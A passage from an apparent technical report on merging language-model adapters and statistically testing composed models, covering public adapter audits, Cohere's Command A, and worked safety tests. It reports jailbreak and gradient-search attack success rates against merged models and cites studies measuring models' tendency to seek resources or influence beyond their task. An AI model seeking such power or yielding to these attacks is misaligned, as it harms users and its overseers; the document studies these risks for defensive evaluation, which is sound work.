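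Ma and colleagues tested their own remedy against attacks. SubSafe-Merge deletes the portion of each task vector that lies in the safety subspace and merges the rest. With the uncensored model at a coefficient of 0.6, it lowered the attack success rate under fixed prompts from 46% to 18% for Qwen and from 31% to 18% for Llama, with no loss in mathematics. As the overlap results suggest, it worked only on components with a high overlap. The rate fell from 62% to 42% for an uncensored model with an overlap of 0.32, but only from 47% to 45% for the one with an overlap of 0.001.

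They also compared SubSafe-Merge with SafeMERGE, which removes a layer's whole update if too much of it lies in the safety subspace. The two methods did equally well under fixed prompts. SafeMERGE seemed more robust under the gradient search, which succeeded on 24% of requests after SafeMERGE and 36% after SubSafe-Merge, but the difference was not statistically significant. The jailbreak templates worked about equally well against both, succeeding on 74% of requests after SafeMERGE and 76% after SubSafe-Merge. They also succeeded on 76% of requests to the unmerged Qwen, so both methods had repaired the damage seen under fixed prompts but not the base model's own vulnerability to the templates.

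## Merging with public adapters and in production

In most of these experiments, researchers chose or trained the parts to suit their question. Outside research, people often merge parts uploaded by strangers. Crisostomi writes that merging separately fine-tuned public models is by far the most common kind of merging in the open-source community, and that the people doing it often lack access to the training data.

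### How common merged models are

Hugging Face, the largest public collection, held 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped which models descend from which. They describe merges as considerably rarer than fine-tuned models, adapters and compressed copies, but give no number. They could recognise a merge only if its uploader had recorded its parent models. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent, so a count based on these records would be a minimum.

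Merges may matter out of proportion to their number. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that merged language models are often more popular than their parents, and that their descendants get 30% more downloads than the descendants of unmerged siblings. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

Neither fact shows that merging improved the models. Merging is so cheap that one person can make dozens of merges and upload only the one with the best score. If 50 equally good models each had a 70% chance of solving any question on a 1,000-question test, the luckiest would score about three points too high. (Merges of the same parts make similar mistakes, so the real advantage from luck would be smaller.)

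### Recycling 958 public adapters

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 adapters that users had uploaded for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and tried to reuse them on 62 language tasks. For each task, they used 100 examples with answers to tune merge coefficients and, separately, to train a new adapter. Earlier work had often left out the comparison with a new adapter, although anyone who has the examples to tune a merge could also train on them.

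The table gives average accuracy for merges of 30 adapters. AdaMerging and the researchers' own method tune a coefficient for each adapter in each weight matrix, while LoraHub tunes one per adapter.

| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter included |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Arrow (routing) | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| Plain average | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
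| AdaMerging, adapters chosen at random | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Own method, adapters chosen by score | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The base model scored 46.7% without any adapter, and the new adapter alone scored 65.7%. Merging public adapters could therefore add 18.5 points to the base model, but simply training on the same examples added 19.0. Most of the merges' gain probably came from the examples too. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 matrices that an adapter can change, so a merge of 30 adapters has up to 6,720 coefficients, and tuning them amounts to a small training run. A plain average, which learns nothing from the examples, added only 2.9 points. (One method, π-Tuning, reached 66.8% without the new adapter, but it trains another adapter of its own during the merge.)

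With the new adapter included, the best merge scored 1.8 points more than the new adapter alone. To test whether the public adapters' skills caused this gain, Liu and colleagues replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size. The merge still scored 67.2%, so only 0.3 points of the gain could depend on what the public adapters had learned.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the additional adapters act as regularisation, stopping the new adapter from fitting its few examples too closely. However, standard forms of regularisation reached at most 65.9%, so this explanation is incomplete. Tuning the new adapter's coefficients without any additional adapters would show how much of the gain comes from adjusting its strength in each matrix.

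Merges did consistently better when Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on the other 61 tasks. As they excluded the most useful of these adapters, the advantage shrank until the merge did about as well as one with random adapters. Helpful transfer therefore seems to need a closely related adapter, and the pool of almost a thousand public ones rarely contained one. This transfer is not evidence of new behaviour, because one related adapter might have helped as much by itself.

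Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, found a small benefit from merging public models without tuning them for a particular task. They took 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, merged random subsets of them, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably beat the base model and every model in the merge on average, generally by less than 1%. A merge can do this by combining the strengths of models that do well on different tests.

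They conclude that more elaborate methods are no better at extracting useful knowledge, but they applied the methods at different strengths. Task arithmetic used a coefficient of 1, while TIES used 0.1 and, by the formula they give, also divided by the number of models. In a merge of 12 models, each surviving change was therefore added at 1/120 of its size. As expected with changes this small, the TIES merges scored almost the same as the base model.

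### Wrong base versions and near-empty adapters

Some public adapters do not fit the model people merge them into. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) describe two faulty adapters they found while preparing a merging experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

The first adapter's page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file and its name, Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA, both gave its base as Llama 3, an earlier release. The second, which its uploader listed as a code specialist, was almost empty, with weight changes totalling 0.02 in length, compared with 1.07 to 16.6 for four sound adapters. LoRA training usually starts with one of the two thin matrices at zero, so an adapter uploaded after little or no training does almost nothing.

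Aharon and colleagues added different sets of adapters to the model at full strength and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics:

| Adapters in the merge | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four sound adapters | 61.5% |
| Four sound adapters and the near-empty one | 61.2% |
| Four sound adapters and the wrong-base one | 38.1% |
| Two sound adapters and both faulty ones | 49.1% |

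The last row is the set they would have used without checking. With this set, merging looked about 12 points more damaging than with the four sound adapters, an overestimate they round to 10 points. The near-empty adapter made almost no difference, so nearly all the extra damage came from the other one.

The paper attributes this damage to the mismatch between releases, which is plausible but unproven. The comparison does not include the adapter alone or on Llama 3, the release it was made for. Its weight changes were almost three times as large as those of the largest working adapter, so it might harm arithmetic on any base model.

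A quick look at the model's answers would not have revealed the wrong base. On ten short prompts, the adapter changed the next-word probabilities by an amount within the range for sound adapters, although the same test did identify the near-empty one. Aharon and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone merging an adapter first compare the base model named in its configuration file with the intended one and measure the length of its weight changes.

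They also applied these checks to 80 adapters drawn at random from search results for two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B version 0.3. Only six passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base and 11 fell below the minimum length. The other 74 were not necessarily defective. The Mistral search mostly returned adapters for versions 0.1 and 0.2, which may work well on those versions. The length check can also mislead. Its minimum is 1.0, but a sound adapter of length 1.07 lowered the model's GSM8K score by 5.3 points by itself, so an adapter slightly below the minimum could also have a substantial effect.

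In the recycling experiment, Liu and colleagues removed adapters with the wrong matrix shapes or invalid numbers. Aharon and colleagues point out that such filters cannot detect when an adapter is used with the wrong release of a model. The experiment's results may therefore not reflect what some of the 958 adapters had learned.

### How a bookkeeping fault can pass for an interaction

Suppose somebody trained an adapter with task vector $\tau$ on an old release, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and somebody else adds it to a new release, $\theta_{\text{new}}$. The result is

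$$\theta_{\text{new}} + \tau = \theta_{\text{old}} + (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) + \tau$$

This already merges two updates, the adapter's and the developer's own changes between releases. The two can interact even without a second adapter.

The fault enters the interaction formula when a tester takes a part's score from its documentation instead of measuring it on the new release. In an invented example, both releases score 70, and the adapter's documentation reports 68 on the old one. On the new release the adapter really scores 48. A second, sound adapter scores 67 there, and the merge of both scores 45. With the documented score, the interaction is

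$$45 - 68 - 67 + 70 = -20$$

and the parts seem to conflict badly. With the measured score it is $45 - 48 - 67 + 70 = 0$. The merge behaves exactly as the sum of its parts predicts, and the problem lies in one of them.

If someone averages four adapters and one is nearly empty, each of the other three enters at a quarter of its strength instead of a third. A skill lost to this dilution may be mistakenly blamed on interference between the adapters.

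Even when the adapters are sound, merging them can do damage without any interaction between them. Aharon and colleagues report GSM8K scores from which the separate effects can be calculated. The code adapter changed the score by −2.2 points, the mathematics adapter by −4.7, the general-language adapter by −5.3 and the medical adapter by +1.6. These add up to −10.6, which predicts a merged score of 60.1%. The actual score was 60.3% in the main experiment and 61.5% in the later run shown in the table, so the interaction is only +0.2 or +1.4 points. The standard error of this estimate could be as large as five points, because it combines several scores. What they call interference is therefore mostly the sum of the adapters' separate effects. The results also show that an adapter's label can mislead, since the one labelled as a mathematics specialist made the model worse at school mathematics.

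The same calculation on Mistral gives a different result. A mathematics adapter raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7%, a general-language adapter lowered it to 36.5%, and the two together scored 44.7%. The interaction is +5.3 points, almost two standard errors above zero, even though the merge scored below the base model. Merging softened the damage from the general-language adapter, so the drop from 49.8% to 44.7% is not evidence that the adapters interfered with each other.

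### Command A, a production merge

A company that trains its own parts can avoid these faults, but the parts can still conflict. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the company built a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses by merging models twice. It first trained a general model to follow instructions, then fine-tuned six copies as experts in code, safety, mathematics, languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It merged the six, trained six new experts from the result using reinforcement learning and related methods, and merged those.

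Both merges were weighted averages, and the developers searched for the weights by hand. More complicated rules did not improve the results significantly. The merged model scored on average 1.8% below the experts, with the largest drop in code, and most of its scores were within 2.5% of the best expert's. Raising one expert's weight usually improved scores in that expert's subject, as expected, but the effect on other subjects was much harder to predict.

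Starting every expert from the same model had two practical benefits. Some experts used special markers, for instance to call a tool, that the others would never have learned if they had started from the raw model. The shared model could also already handle long documents, which made it easier to keep that ability during later training, which tended to damage it.

Cohere still found what it calls collisions, in which one expert made the merged model worse at another expert's subject. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' overlapping training sets could cause them. As a hypothetical example (Cohere doesn't publish one), if one expert learned to give only the answer and another to put it in a template, an average of the two might do neither reliably. An automatic test could then record a lost skill when the model had lost only the format.

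### Merging with one expert left out

Cohere used leave-one-out merges to find collisions between experts. It merged all the experts, then repeated the merge without one of them and compared the scores. If the code score rises when the safety expert is left out, that expert may be lowering it.

Removing an expert from an average also changes the weights of the others, because the weights must add up to 1. With six equal experts, each has a weight of 1/6. After one is removed, the others each have 1/5, which makes them 20% stronger. The code score could rise for this reason alone, without any collision. Replacing the missing expert with the common starting model avoids this problem by keeping the other five at 1/6. If the code score still rises, the missing expert was doing harm. It might have done the same harm when merged with the starting model alone, so showing an interaction also requires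 testing that merge.

Leave-one-out merging can also miss the cause of a failure. If the safety expert and the language expert each do enough damage to break the code skill on their own, the skill stays broken when either one is removed, so the test implicates neither. Finding this kind of failure requires removing both at once.

Cohere responded to collisions by training each expert on a small amount of data from the other subjects, which kept the experts compatible. The developers concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than getting the best possible performance from each, and in some merges the strongest reasoning models gave worse results than weaker ones. These findings rest on the developers' experience, since Cohere publishes no scores with and without the additional data.

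Cohere also trained the model further after merging. A short round of fine-tuning brought many scores up to the expert's level or above. A longer phase, which Cohere calls polishing, then repaired faults left by merging and improved the model's style. Human judges preferred an earlier merged version to GPT-4o in 30.0% of programming comparisons, and the final model in 46.8%. Cohere says polishing had the biggest effect on whether the model answered safely and helpfully. The published safety results are for the polished model, so they cannot show how safe the merged model was before polishing.

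Command A is good evidence that merging can preserve many skills at a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it produces new behaviour. Some scores improved after merging, but Cohere does not report which questions the merged model solved that all the experts had failed.

### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

There seems to be no well-documented case in which a released merge surprised or harmed its users because of the combination itself. Cohere found its collisions during development, and the wrong-base adapter was found in an experiment. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because a user who noticed something strange would have to know that the model was a merge, find its parts and test them separately to trace it to the merge. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent.

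Documentation also gets shorter as people build on one another's models. Laufer and colleagues found that about two-thirds of models have a model card, a page describing the model and its uses, and that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. Some lines of descent are almost 40 generations long.

Observing public models can show how often people record merges, which ones they download and which practical faults occur, but observation alone cannot show why a merged model behaves as it does. If the base model and parts are available, an outsider can test them to find out whether a behaviour is new. Testing other coefficients, or leaving out a part, also requires the merge recipe. Explaining why one part already behaves strangely may require its training data, which uploaders often keep private. Sparse records, for example, made it hard for Liu and colleagues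 to tell why public adapters had helped so little. The adapters may have been incompatible with the new one, or the selection method may have missed the useful ones.

Controlled experiments avoid the problem by using parts with known histories, such as the skill pairs that researchers trained for GSM-Hard. *MergeBench* (2025), a set of tests for merging specialised language models, reports that many public models are unsuitable for systematic comparisons because their quality and documentation are uneven. It adds that two models with the same base can be impossible to merge if someone has changed one model's architecture or how it splits text into word pieces.

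## How to test one composed system

Someone who has the parts and the merge recipe can run controlled experiments that an outside observer cannot. These experiments have to include the composed system itself, because accurate results for the parts can still lead to a wrong forecast for the whole. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point about chains of test results in general. Suppose one study links a system's benchmark score to the errors in its drafts, and another measures how many errors human reviewers remove. Both can be right, but combining them gives a wrong forecast of the remaining errors if reviewers catch fewer errors in drafts from high-scoring systems.

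### Recording the system

The tester starts by recording enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system. Song and Zheng describe a merge recipe as the chosen models, each model's share of the mix in each layer, and any reordering or repetition of layers. A full record also includes the exact release of the base model, a copy of every part, the merging rule with its settings and random seed, and the numerical precision. The tester also checks for wrong base versions and near-empty adapters at this stage.

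A merge coefficient is hard to interpret without the merge rule. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), the coefficient multiplies the average of the task vectors and defaults to $1/K$ for $K$ parts, so with four parts, each is added at 1/16 of its strength. In ordinary task arithmetic, a coefficient of 1/4 would add each part at a quarter of its strength. Keeping a copy of the merged weights removes the ambiguity.

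The record should also include the hardware, software, prompt template and sampling settings. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that even with greedy decoding, rounding errors can make the same weights give different answers on different hardware, or when a server processes a request alongside different ones. They cite accuracy differences of up to 9% for models that reason before answering.

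For a routed system, the tester also needs the router's weights, the number of modules it selects at each layer, and a log of its choices for every token. The log shows which combinations of modules the test covered.

Before comparing different models, the tester should compare the composed system with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan asked each model 180 questions about whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, then asked them again. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. One unmodified model's score also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is better to run every comparison on the same server.

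### What each comparison rules out

Each version of the model in the experiment is called an arm. Every arm gets the same questions, prompts and scoring.

| Arm | Likely explanation if it behaves like the composed system |
|---|---|
| Base model | The behaviour was there before anyone trained the parts |
| Each part at full strength | The composed system inherited the behaviour |
| Each part at its strength in the merge | Changing the strength of one part is enough |
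| One part merged with an unrelated part of the same length | Almost any second part would do |
| One part merged with random changes of the same length | Disturbing the weights is enough |
| Jointly trained model | The mixture of training data is enough |

If all the merge coefficients are 1, the second and third rows are the same arm. Otherwise the test needs both, with the full-strength part used to judge whether a behaviour is new and the weakened part used to calculate the interaction.

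The control merges matter because random numbers can produce most of the apparent benefit of merging, as Liu and colleagues found with public adapters. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) reports a similar check that mixed random noise into the same weight matrices at the same ratios as the merge. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the merge scored 81.71% and the noisy model 78.05%, a difference of six problems. On MBPP, another programming test, the gap was less than half a point. Most results favoured the merge, but comparing it only with the unmodified model would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

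The control part has to match the part it replaces in length. *DisTaC* reports that a single oversized task vector harmed every merging method tested, with losses of up to 14%. An unrelated part that is much longer than the original could therefore do damage that has nothing to do with its subject. If $\tau_2$ is the original part and $\tau_c$ the control, the tester can use

$$\tau_c' = \frac{\|\tau_2\|}{\|\tau_c\|}\,\tau_c$$

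and preferably apply this separately to each layer, since two vectors of equal total length can concentrate their changes in different places.

A single unrelated part may also give an unrepresentative result, so it is better to test with two or three. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that the choice of tasks significantly affected how much performance a merge lost, while the choice of merging method did not. Changing the merging method, for example from task arithmetic to TIES, is therefore a weak substitute for changing the unrelated part.

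Gains may also come from tuning. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026), which sets out a protocol for combining frozen expert models, calls for strong baselines built from the experts' predictions and a separate check on the capacity of whatever combines them. For a merge, this means comparing the merged model with a simple combination of its parts' answers. If the merge coefficients were tuned on 100 examples, the control merges should be tuned on the same 100.

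### A worked decision

Suppose a company merges a medical adapter and a coding adapter into a chat model, both with a coefficient of 1. It decides in advance how much extra risk to accept: the merged model may comply with harmful requests at most 2 percentage points more often than the worse of the two parts. It then gives every arm the same 600 harmful requests, once each. The models comply with the following numbers:

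| | Without the coding adapter | With the coding adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the medical adapter | 12 (2.0%) | 18 (3.0%) |
| With the medical adapter | 24 (4.0%) | 54 (9.0%) |

The interaction is 54 − 24 − 18 + 12 = 24 requests, or 4.0 points. To find its margin of error, the company goes back to the individual requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by their difference on each question instead of by their total scores, and the same idea works for four. For request $i$, let $m_i$, $a_i$, $b_i$ and $o_i$ be 1 if the merged model, the medical part, the coding part and the base model respectively comply, and 0 if they refuse. Then

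$$d_i = m_i - a_i - b_i + o_i, \qquad I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \text{SE}(I) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. The 600 requests divide up like this:

| Models that comply | Requests | $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 538 | 0 |
| All four | 10 | 0 |
| Medical part and merged model | 10 | 0 |
| Coding part and merged model | 6 | 0 |
| Merged model only | 28 | +1 |
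| Base model only | 2 | +1 |
| Medical part only | 4 | −1 |
| Coding part only | 2 | −1 |

The standard deviation is 0.242, so the standard error is 0.99 points and the 95% confidence interval is 2.1 to 5.9 points. Treating the four scores as independent would give a wider interval, 0.7 to 7.3 points, because it ignores how often the models agree.

The interaction is clearly above zero, but it mixes several kinds of request. Two of its 24 net requests come from those that only the base model complied with, which are not evidence of a new failure. The 28 requests that only the merged model answered are the direct evidence of one.

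McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the merged model is really worse than one of its parts. It uses only the requests on which the two models disagree. The merged model complied and the medical part refused on 28 + 6 = 34 requests, and the reverse happened on 4. If the two models were equally safe, each of these 38 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4 is

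$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{38}}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{38}{k} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

The factor of 2 covers uneven splits in both directions. Kübler and colleagues leave it out because they test only for a decline. In their example, two models near 50% accuracy disagree on a tenth of the questions. An unpaired comparison then overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so it can miss a real decline.

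A stricter comparison pools the base model and both parts, counting a request as a failure if any of the three complies. Together they fail on 34 requests. The merged model refuses 8 of these but fails on 28 others. A split of 28 to 8 has a probability of about 0.001 under the same coin-toss assumption. This comparison is biased against finding new failures in the merged model, since the other three models have three chances to fail by luck and the merged model has only one. It could also miss new failures if the merge fixed enough old ones. Repeating the 28 requests several times on every arm would show which failures are stable.

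In the control arms, the medical part complies with 26 requests when merged with an unrelated poetry part of matched length, and with 25 when merged with random changes. The coding part merged with the poetry part complies with 20. All three counts are far below the 54 for the medical and coding parts merged together, so the failures seem specific to that combination. A jointly trained model complies with 21, so the mixture of data does not explain the failures.

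The merged model's rate is 5.0 points above the medical part's, with a paired 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.0. The whole interval is above the 2-point limit, so the company does not release the model. It could use the jointly trained model instead, or lower the merge coefficients. It would need to test a merge with new coefficients on fresh requests, because choosing the coefficients on these 600 would make the new merge's results on them look too good.

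Setting the limit and the main comparison in advance also prevents the company from running many comparisons and reporting only the convenient ones. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library for paired comparisons of this kind and reanalyses a public ranking of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

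### How many trials a rare harm needs

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
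|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is $3/p$. Bounding the failure rate below 1% takes 473 trials if the plan allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

If a system refuses all 50 harmful prompts in a test, the result rules out only compliance rates above 5.8%. A system that complies with 1% of harmful requests would pass such a test 61% of the time, and one that complies with 2% would pass 36% of the time.

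Small tests are just as weak at detecting a change. With 50 prompts, McNemar's two-sided test reaches the usual 5% level only if at least six answers switch from refusal to compliance, even if none switches back. A rise of five answers, or 10 points, would not be significant. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test would detect 80% of the time. For Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. The minimum detectable interaction is about 2.8 points for the invented company's 600 requests, and would be almost 10 points for 50 requests of the same kind.

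The trials also have to be independent. Asking one question 299 times measures the failure rate for that question only. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question about the model's attitudes, but treated all six as a single unit when calculating the margin of error. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

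Repeated answers to the same question reduce the noise in an average score, but each extra answer helps less. In Miller's example, where questions are evenly spread from very easy to very hard, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour.

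Scoring mistakes raise the number of trials needed further. Kaplan's automatic judge flagged only 77% of a set of medical answers known to be harmful. If a judge misses 23% of failures, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.77%, and ruling it out takes 388 clean trials instead of 299. These numbers don't apply to an attacker who searches for a prompt that works, because the attacker's prompts are not a random sample.

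### What to measure

Song and Zheng's diagram of the usual merging process ends with an evaluation on the tasks of the original models. That can reveal lost skills, but new behaviour may appear on questions that belong to none of those tasks. A broader test covers at least the following:

- **Problems that need both skills.** The tester should also ask each step separately, to distinguish a failure to combine the skills from the loss of one of them.
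- **Harmful and harmless requests.** A model can become more dangerous by refusing too little or less useful by refusing too much. XSTest, a public set of prompts, contains unsafe requests and safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.
- **Narrow and broad harms.** If one part learned from medical advice, the test needs medical questions as well as general ones.
- **Behaviour under attack.** Fixed prompts are not enough, so the test also needs attacks that adapt to the model.
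- **General ability.** Ma and colleagues point out that a merge that has lost its abilities may refuse everything and look safe. They therefore report a capability score beside every safety score.

Keeping these scores separate is also better than averaging them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a fine-tuned model on seven aspects of its behaviour. The overall score did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

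A composed system that can reason before it answers needs testing with reasoning both on and off, because this setting can matter as much as the choice of questions. Kaplan fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions, and its answers about seeking resources were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave harmful medical answers 42% of the time and did 30 points worse on the questions about resources. This was a single fine-tuned model rather than a composed system, but nothing suggests that merging would remove the problem.

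Prompt templates can hide interactions between merged parts. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) compared a merge of code and safety adapters with a merge of code and mathematics adapters. They predicted each merge's next-word probabilities by adding up the separate effects of its parts, then measured how far the actual probabilities were from the prediction. They divided that distance by the merge's total distance from the base model.

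On plain code prompts, the ratio was 6.9 percentage points higher for the code and safety merge than for the code and mathematics merge. The difference shrank to 0.3 points with the same prompts in the instruction template used to train the adapters, and grew to 12.5 points in a chat template the adapters had never seen. Testing only with the training template could therefore miss most of the difference between the two merges.

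Zhu attributes the small ratio to its larger denominator, because the training template makes the parts move the output much further from the base model. The interaction had not necessarily disappeared. With six merged parts instead of two, the same template made the ratio larger. Anyone who uses such a ratio should also report its numerator, and should test the system in both the training template and the one its users will get.

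### Reading the results

The comparisons lead to four main readings. They apply to single behaviours, so one system can need several of them.

| Reading | Parts | Composed system |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | At least one part shows the behaviour by itself | Shows it |
| Diluted | A part shows it at full strength but not at its strength in the merge | Does not show it |
| Interfering | A part shows it even at its strength in the merge | Does not show it |
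| New | Neither the base model nor any part shows it | Shows it |

The merged model gave 54 harmful answers in the company's test. Of these, 26 were to requests that at least one part had also answered, so those failures are inherited. The other 28 are new, provided they recur when the test is repeated. An average over all 600 requests would not have separated the two kinds of failure.

Dilution and interference both look like a lost ability, but they need different remedies. A larger coefficient may restore a diluted skill, but with interference it may only move the damage to the other part. If merging with an unrelated part causes the same loss, the skill is probably fragile in general. If only the original pairing causes it, the conflict is specific to that pair, and retraining one part on some of the other's data may help, as Cohere found with its experts.

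A new behaviour may also be a threshold effect, as in the earlier example of refusal margins, rather than an interaction inside the network. If the tester can read the model's word probabilities, measuring the margin in every arm can show which it is. With a threshold effect, the changes that each part makes to the margin on its own add up to the change seen in the merged model.

Many tests will not establish any of the four readings. When a test finds no difference, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the company had used only 50 requests and measured an interaction of exactly zero, the bound would have been about 5.6 points in either direction, so the test could not have ruled out the 4-point interaction that the company found with 600 requests.

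The obvious remedy is to use more questions, but some are more useful than others. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions on which the two models are unlikely to disagree, since these take compute to run but give no information about a change. They cut MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, by almost half while keeping most of the questions on which the models disagreed. This works for detecting whether a merge has changed something, but not for estimating how often the system causes harm, because the remaining questions are no longer a representative sample.

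## Which combinations to test, and when to test again

A company with 20 adapters can combine them into 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million subsets of any size. If each adapter can be off or run at one of three strengths, there are $4^{20}$ possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion. At ten minutes per test and one strength per adapter, testing all the pairs would take about 32 hours, all the triples about eight days, and all the subsets about 20 years. It is therefore often practical to test every pair at one strength, but not every possible combination.

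More tests also mean more false alarms. If none of the 190 pairs had a problem, tests at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about nine or ten of them. Retesting the flagged pairs on new questions removes most of these false alarms.

### Covering arrays

Software engineers have the same problem with program settings. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, found that one or two settings were enough to trigger most of the reported software failures they studied, and none needed more than six settings acting together. Combinatorial testing uses this pattern by checking many pairs of settings in each run.

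The tool for this is a covering array, a list of configurations in which every pair of settings goes through all four on/off combinations at least once. Four adapters have 16 subsets, but five configurations cover all their pairs:

| Configuration | Adapter A | Adapter B | Adapter C | Adapter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | on | off | on |
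| 4 | on | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | on | on | on |

For example, A and B are both off in configuration 1 and both on in configurations 2 and 3. Only A is on in configuration 4, and only B is on in configuration 5.

For 20 adapters, eight configurations are enough. One has every adapter off. In the other seven, each adapter is on in four, and no two adapters have the same four. There are $\binom{7}{4} = 35$ ways to choose four configurations out of seven, so this works for up to 35 adapters. Any two choices of four out of seven overlap, so every pair is on together at least once. Because the two choices differ, each adapter is also on at least once without the other. (Eight is the minimum, since a theorem from 1973 shows that seven configurations can cover at most 15 adapters.)

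### Why a clean result does not clear the pairs

Running eight tests instead of 190 saves work, but the seven configurations with adapters switched on contain more than 11 adapters each on average. Although a fault that needs two settings usually appears in ordinary software whenever both are on, the other adapters in a merge can hide it.

Averaging many adapters hides interactions between them by shrinking each adapter's coefficient, which is 1/2 in an average of two and 1/11 in an average of 11. The second-order interaction between two adapters is proportional to the product of their coefficients, so it falls from 1/4 to 1/121 of its full size, a factor of about 30. Adding all 11 at full strength avoids this, but the sum may damage the model so badly that it can't write a coherent answer to any request, harmful or not.

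A third adapter can also mask a dangerous pair. In the earlier example, two parts together lowered the refusal margin to −0.2. If a third part raises it by 0.5, the merge of all three refuses with a margin of 0.3 and passes the test, although the pair fails. A failure in a set of 11 is hard to trace, because the set contains 55 pairs and the cause may not be a pair.

Covering arrays remain useful for testing the software around the model, for instance to find adapters that crash the server when it loads them together. They may also suit routed systems better than merges, since a router can use modules at full strength. But the router may never use two available modules for the same question, so the tester has to check the router's log.

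### Predicting which parts will merge well

Since exhaustive testing is impossible, it would help to know which combinations are most likely to go wrong. Distances between the parts are an obvious candidate. Dai and Meinardus at the company Sakana AI tried them in Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, which describes a system that evolves many merged models from three starting experts. The distance from each expert to the base model failed as a predictor. The Llama 3 experts looked evenly matched by that measure but merged poorly. Dai and colleagues then measured the distance $d$ between each pair of experts and calculated

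$$\text{similarity ratio} = \frac{\text{smallest } d}{\text{largest } d}$$

A low ratio means that two of the experts are much closer to each other than to the third.

| Starting experts | Ratio | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.047 | good |
| Qwen2.5, chosen by the researchers | 0.097 | good |
| DeepSeek | 0.642 | best of all |
| Llama 3 | 0.786 | poor |
| Qwen2.5, official experts | 0.834 | poor |

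Dai and colleagues count this as four correct predictions out of five, with DeepSeek as the exception because it has no clear pair. But they derived the rule from these same five cases, so it hasn't been tested on new ones. A cut-off at 0.7 would get all five right, but it is easy to fit a rule to so few cases. Even an irrelevant measure would perfectly separate three good results from two poor ones, in one direction or the other, one time in five.

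They also measured success mainly by how many questions at least one model in a group of merged models could solve, which is not what a safety tester needs to know. They report that DeepSeek did best. But on the tasks the system generated during evolution, the merged DeepSeek models solved 100 that all three starting experts failed, and failed 149 that at least one expert solved. For Qwen2, the counts were 153 and 23. These counts probably make merging look better than it is, because the comparison used the merged models that scored best on the same tasks. Even so, they show that a group of models can merge well by one measure and still lose many abilities.

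How developers train the parts may also matter. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every word piece. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Task Vector Is an Island*, used this method to train students from teachers trained with reinforcement learning. They merged students with students and teachers with teachers, using four merging rules on each of two base models. The merged students had a higher average score than the merged teachers in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the separate students were weaker than their teachers.

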